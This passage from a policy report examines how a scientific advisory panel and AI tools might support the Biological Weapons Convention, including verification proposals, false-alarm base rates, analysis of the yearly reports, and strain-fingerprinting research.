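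Another difficulty is that private companies know the most about the newest models. Much of the evidence on uplift for trained scientists comes from a company's tests of its own products. A panel without access to company scientists could end up assessing outdated models, but Revill and colleagues insist that participants must be free from commercial as well as political influence. The panel could meet both needs if company scientists gave evidence and independent members wrote the report. It would still have no power to make a company disclose anything. None of the four speakers at the February briefing on frontier AI worked for a company that develops such models.

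There is also a dispute over who frames the questions. A panel's report will focus on restrictions if the panel is asked how AI might lower the barriers to a weapon, and on access if it is asked how AI might spread the benefits of biology. When Revill described the European Union's use of scoping papers, Rosenstand asked who would draft them for the BWC. According to the summary, Revill described the EU's drafting as collective. In the BWC, collective drafting would give the job to the delegations already deadlocked over transfer controls.

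Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli recommend a balance between topics that members agree in advance and freedom to take up unexpected ones. For AI, that freedom matters more than advance agreement. Members could reasonably set most of the programme themselves, provided that the panel can add an urgent question without asking permission. Governments that fear an unwelcome finding will resist that provision. A participant in UNIDIR's August dialogue suggested recording dissenting views openly in the final report, which would partly address the problem because one expert's objection would not stop the others from publishing.

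### Laboratories and national governments

Much of the practical work does not need the treaty. An AI company can tighten a model's safeguards within days, and a government can require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Lopez Conte describes two tools that could help. RAND's Risk Index Observatory grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk, so that regulators can pick out the dangerous ones without restricting the rest. IBBIS, a biosecurity standards organisation, provides open-source software for screening DNA orders, along with a map of the rules in more than fifty regulatory frameworks. NTI also publishes regular scans of AI and biology.

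These measures leave gaps, such as open-source design tools and DNA suppliers that do not screen their orders. National regulation is also a weak defence against a government that wants biological weapons. The BWC binds governments directly, and only its members, acting together, can decide whether a new capability changes how they apply it.

An advisory body would also make national action easier, and 35 of 41 respondents in 2021 thought national implementation was an important or essential subject for it. Countries with large research establishments, such as the United States and Britain, would learn little from a BWC panel about the latest models. A health ministry with no AI specialists would gain more, because it now relies on whatever companies and richer governments choose to publish. A yearly assessment written for all members would give it an independent account.

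## Whether AI can help check that states comply

A scientific panel could tell BWC members what a new technology makes possible, but not whether one of them is using it to build a weapon. That is unusually hard to find out in biology. Vaccine and weapons programmes share so much equipment that an inspector learns little from finding a fermenter. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a plant's records, but measuring quantities is of little use with bacteria, because a state could destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards from a small sample.

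After the VEREX experts met four times, member governments spent several years negotiating a verification protocol. Parts of the pharmaceutical industry objected to intrusive checks. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed.

### Revill's 2024 article

Revill worked on verification at UNIDIR, and wrote a study of it for the institute with Lennane (Revill and Lennane, 2022). He followed it with a primer of his own, *Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023). In a March 2024 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he pointed to two technical changes since 2001: analysts can now learn much more from publicly available information, and microbial forensics, which examines microbes for clues to their origin, has improved. He also saw some political movement in December 2023, when the Working Group discussed compliance and verification for three days without getting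 stuck on the failed protocol.

Even so, he saw a gap between what is technically possible and what governments regard as politically feasible and affordable. Many governments were only beginning to work out what they meant by verification, a hurdle he calls conceptual clarity. A system meant to reassure members about declared laboratories needs different evidence from one meant to find a secret programme. Until members choose between these aims, nobody can say how well an AI tool would work.

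Governments also disagreed about routine inspections, which can work for other weapons. Before the pandemic the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspected 241 facilities a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out 2,975 verification missions in 2022. Russia and China were among the countries that indicated support for some form of routine inspection in biology. The United States doubted its value, partly because there are so many places to inspect. Revill notes that about 17,000 institutions published papers on biology in 2022. He thought routine inspections might be technically possible, but that members still had to find out how much confidence they would add and what they were willing to pay.

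He suggested setting up a new version of VEREX to evaluate old and new verification technologies, and having a geographically representative group of willing states run trial inspections. He also warned that no system governments would accept and pay for could guarantee detection of every biological weapon, but said that several measures together could give members considerably more confidence and a way to investigate credible allegations. By that standard, an AI tool could be worth having even if it missed some violators, as long as it made the other measures work better.

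### Trump's proposal and Revill's reply

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead efforts to enforce the BWC, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the US government had rejected the 2001 protocol and shown little interest in verification since. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The White House did not publish a plan to accompany it.

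Supporters of stronger verification mostly tried to use the announcement. NTI welcomed it and pointed to its own work applying machine learning to nuclear proliferation. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised BWC members to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more time using the political opening. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, made to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, Lentzos (2025) called the renewed attention both an opportunity and a responsibility.

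Revill replied in the Bulletin on 6 October 2025 with "How AI can—and cannot—improve verification of the Biological Weapons Convention". He argued that AI could play a supporting role but was not a complete solution. The Trench counts his article among several cautious responses that outlined how AI might support verification, or help states submit and analyse their confidence-building measures. His position had changed little since 2024. AI might narrow the technical part of the gap he had described, but governments would still have to agree on what to verify and who should do it.

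The American follow-up did not settle either question. The United States submitted no working paper on the proposal to the Working Group in December 2025. On 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the initiative at a lunchtime side event in Geneva. He said AI could improve the yearly reports and help states fill them in, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate incidents, and strengthen the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to prepare AI for verification and ensure its effectiveness, the speakers avoided the questions.

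Most of the uses on DiNanno's list would help governments carry out the treaty at home. A country that screens DNA orders well makes it harder for a terrorist to obtain a pathogen, but other members learn little from the screening about what that country's own military laboratories are doing.

### What public information can show

An AI verification system would need data to analyse, and without inspections most of it would have to come from public sources. Revill discusses these sources in an essay with three UNIDIR colleagues, Clarisse Bertherat, Jaroslav Krasny and Louison Mazeaud, in the NTI collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*. They argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient to discourage states from developing biological weapons.

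Part of the case for transparency comes from history. States have started biological weapons programmes because they suspected, sometimes wrongly, that an enemy had one. After the First World War, incomplete knowledge of German sabotage against animals made several other countries interested in biological weapons. Better information might have eased some of those fears.

Analysts can now gather much of this information without a government's cooperation. Scientific papers can show that an institution has taken up a new subject, and company records can show a surge in purchases of specialised equipment. Staff sometimes post photographs that reveal what a laboratory contains. Analysts can also watch particular sites and look for unusual outbreaks of disease. Bertherat and colleagues mention classification algorithms and natural language processing among the methods for handling such material.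 AI could help most with this work, because no human team could read everything that 17,000 institutions publish.

But none of these sources is likely to be conclusive by itself. Company data may be unreliable, outbreak monitoring produces false positives, and an analyst who expects to find a weapons programme may read innocent facts as signs of one. Bertherat and colleagues recommend using several methods and analysts from different regions who know the languages and cultures involved.

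They also doubt that rival governments would believe the results. If a Western organisation reported signs of a weapons programme, a country hostile to the West would probably dismiss the report. It would probably dismiss an American AI system's findings too, however accurate they were. For everyone to trust the system, as Trump promised, other governments would need to test it and have a say in what data it used.

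Transparency also needs follow-up. Bertherat and colleagues call for a way to ask a state about suspicious information, protected as far as possible from political exploitation, and a way to investigate if the answer is unsatisfactory. They add that AI-generated disinformation makes the questioning process more urgent, because someone can combine a few genuine facts with false ones to accuse an innocent country.

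### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate AI system would produce mostly false alarms, because violators are rare. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Revill's, that the world has 50,000 biological facilities and 5 violate the treaty. If an AI system caught 99 per cent of violators and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other facilities, it would flag about 5 violators and 500 facilities that comply.

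| | Facilities | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating the treaty | 5 | 99% | about 5 |
| Complying with the treaty | 49,995 | 1% | about 500 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Nobody can tell from the alarms alone which ones are real, so people have to follow up on all of them. At the OPCW's pre-pandemic rate of 241 inspections a year, visiting every flagged facility would take more than two years.

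AI is attractive in this example because inspectors would have about 505 places to consider instead of 50,000, and they would probably miss none of the violators. A second test with the same accuracy would leave about five real alarms and five false ones, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. An unusual vaccine plant would probably mislead both systems if they read the same papers and purchase records. A visit or a conversation with the plant's staff provides a different kind of evidence.

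Assuming an accuracy of 99 per cent is also very generous. Developers need confirmed violations to train and test such a system, and few are available. In their introduction to the NTI collection, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a study of the 44 countries that have been suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. It concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. The suspicions were therefore often wrong, even though the people who held them had access to far more context than a computer program would have. A system trained on past suspicions would learn some of the same mistakes.

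A false alarm could do more harm than wasting an inspector's time. If suspicion has led states to start weapons programmes, publishing a list of 500 suspect facilities could make the problem worse. It would be safer to respond to each alarm with a confidential question, under a procedure that members had agreed in advance. The BWC allows consultations but has no standing body to assess the answers.

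Smith, Brockmann and Bromley reach a similar conclusion in the SIPRI paper *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026). They point out that members have no agreed procedure for assessing, challenging or acting on an AI system's analysis, and warn that without shared standards for the data and models, AI could deepen disagreements about compliance. They describe the use of AI in BWC verification as still largely conceptual.

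### Laboratories, exports and yearly reports

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about routine work. Many laboratories already keep digital records of their stocks, their equipment and who enters the building. A machine learning model can learn what is normal for a laboratory and flag departures, such as samples leaving storage unusually often. An inspector then knows which records and dates to examine. Pharmaceutical manufacturers already use similar methods to monitor production, but there is little public evidence of their use for laboratory oversight.

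This could help a national regulator a good deal. It is less useful against a government that runs a secret programme, because that government controls the records and the regulator. An outside inspector could use it only if the state handed over its data and the inspector could check that they were complete.

AI can also help with export controls by speeding up the first sorting when officials and companies have to decide whether a product is on a control list. But Smith and colleagues report that publicly available chatbots often get the classification wrong when given the lists and a product description. The models fail to track the rules' many conditions and exceptions. Some organisations instead use tools that take an exporter through a series of questions and pass difficult cases to specialist staff. This makes better use of AI's strengths, because most cases are simple.

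The yearly reports are probably the easiest place for the BWC to start. They arrive as scanned forms, electronic templates and free text, which makes them hard to compare. A language model could extract the same details from each one and flag a laboratory that appears one year and disappears the next. It could also help a small ministry assemble its report from information held by several departments. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could build trust by helping them compare and interpret what they already share.

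Many states report too little for this to go far. Smith and colleagues give figures from the treaty's Implementation Support Unit:

- 60 of the 189 members have reported every year since 2020.
- 76 have reported in some of those years.
- 53 have not reported in that period, and 35 of these have never reported at all.

Smith and colleagues attribute the missing reports mostly to a lack of staff and administrative capacity, and partly to political resistance. If they are right, software that makes reports easier to write could lead more states to submit them. The number of members that have never reported is already falling. It was 47 in December 2023, according to Bertherat and colleagues, and 35 by mid-2025.

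More reports would still leave gaps, because the forms do not cover everything an investigator would want to know. A language model can read the reports faster than a diplomat, but it cannot find signs that the forms leave out. Lopez Conte describes a project in which King's College London and VERTIC, an organisation that works on treaty verification, borrowed a method from nuclear inspections. The researchers mapped the routes from acquiring an agent to having a weapon and identified signs that someone might observe along the way. They then checked whether the BWC's existing reports would capture those signs, and found important gaps.

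The BWC also has no established system for regularly assessing the reports and clearing up ambiguities, which particularly concerns Bertherat and colleagues. AI would make that work cheaper, but members would still have to assign it to someone. Some states have gone further than reporting and invited foreign experts to review parts of their national systems. These exercises have involved 35 countries, but the host chooses the reviewers and what they may see, so a state with something to hide can keep it out of the review.

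### Hopes for better detection

The most hopeful account of how AI could help catch violators comes from the US National Defense University. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expect it to help in three ways. Models trained on genetic sequences could distinguish engineered organisms from natural ones. Other systems could search scientific and commercial data for suspicious patterns of purchases and collaboration. AI could also combine medical and environmental data to give earlier warning of an outbreak and help investigators judge whether someone caused it. Annett and colleagues argue that these uses would deter violations by making discovery more likely.

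The argument about deterrence is reasonable, because even a moderate chance of exposure might put off a government considering a secret programme. But these systems would detect signs of engineering, which is not the same as detecting a violation. Scientists engineer organisms every day for medicine and agriculture, and a state can make a weapon from a natural strain that shows no sign of engineering. The BWC's ban also depends on purpose, which a genetic sequence does not reveal.

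DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the second part of the same paper, also warn that adversaries could use AI to work out what a monitoring system can detect and then deceive it. This is a reason to keep some inspection methods independent of AI. It also makes any fixed accuracy figure doubtful, because a system tested on past cases might do worse against someone who had studied it. By February 2026, Annett and Giordano had moved close to Revill's position. In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) conclude that AI can assist analysts but cannot replace human judgment about compliance when so much depends on the answer.

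Tristan Volpe of the US Naval Postgraduate School is more doubtful about verification in general. His essay for the NTI collection judges a technology by how closely it connects civilian and military activity, and how easily an outsider can tell the two apart. In biotechnology, civilian and military users rely on the same technology and their work looks much alike, so Volpe places it in a "dead zone" for arms control agreements that states can verify.

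The two problems make each other worse. When peaceful and military work look alike, inspectors need extensive access to tell them apart, but that access exposes commercial and military secrets if the same technology is used throughout the economy. A state complying with the treaty therefore has good reasons to refuse, and its refusal looks the same as a violator's. An AI system that needs detailed laboratory data would run into this problem too.

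AI might be able to check a process without revealing its details to inspectors. VERIBIO, a research project at two universities in Hamburg, is attempting this. According to Lopez Conte, the researchers use an AI model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. If the fingerprint changes, someone may have replaced the strain with one that produces a harmful agent. Inspectors would get a warning, and the company's process would stay confidential.

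The project is at an early stage, and it could monitor only plants that a state had declared and opened to inspection. Still, it answers Volpe better than a system that searches public data, because it deals with the secrecy that makes states refuse inspections. The trial inspections Revill proposed in 2024 would be a good way to test it. Willing companies could let inspectors into working vaccine plants, have someone secretly substitute a harmless strain in some of them, and see how often the system detected the switch.
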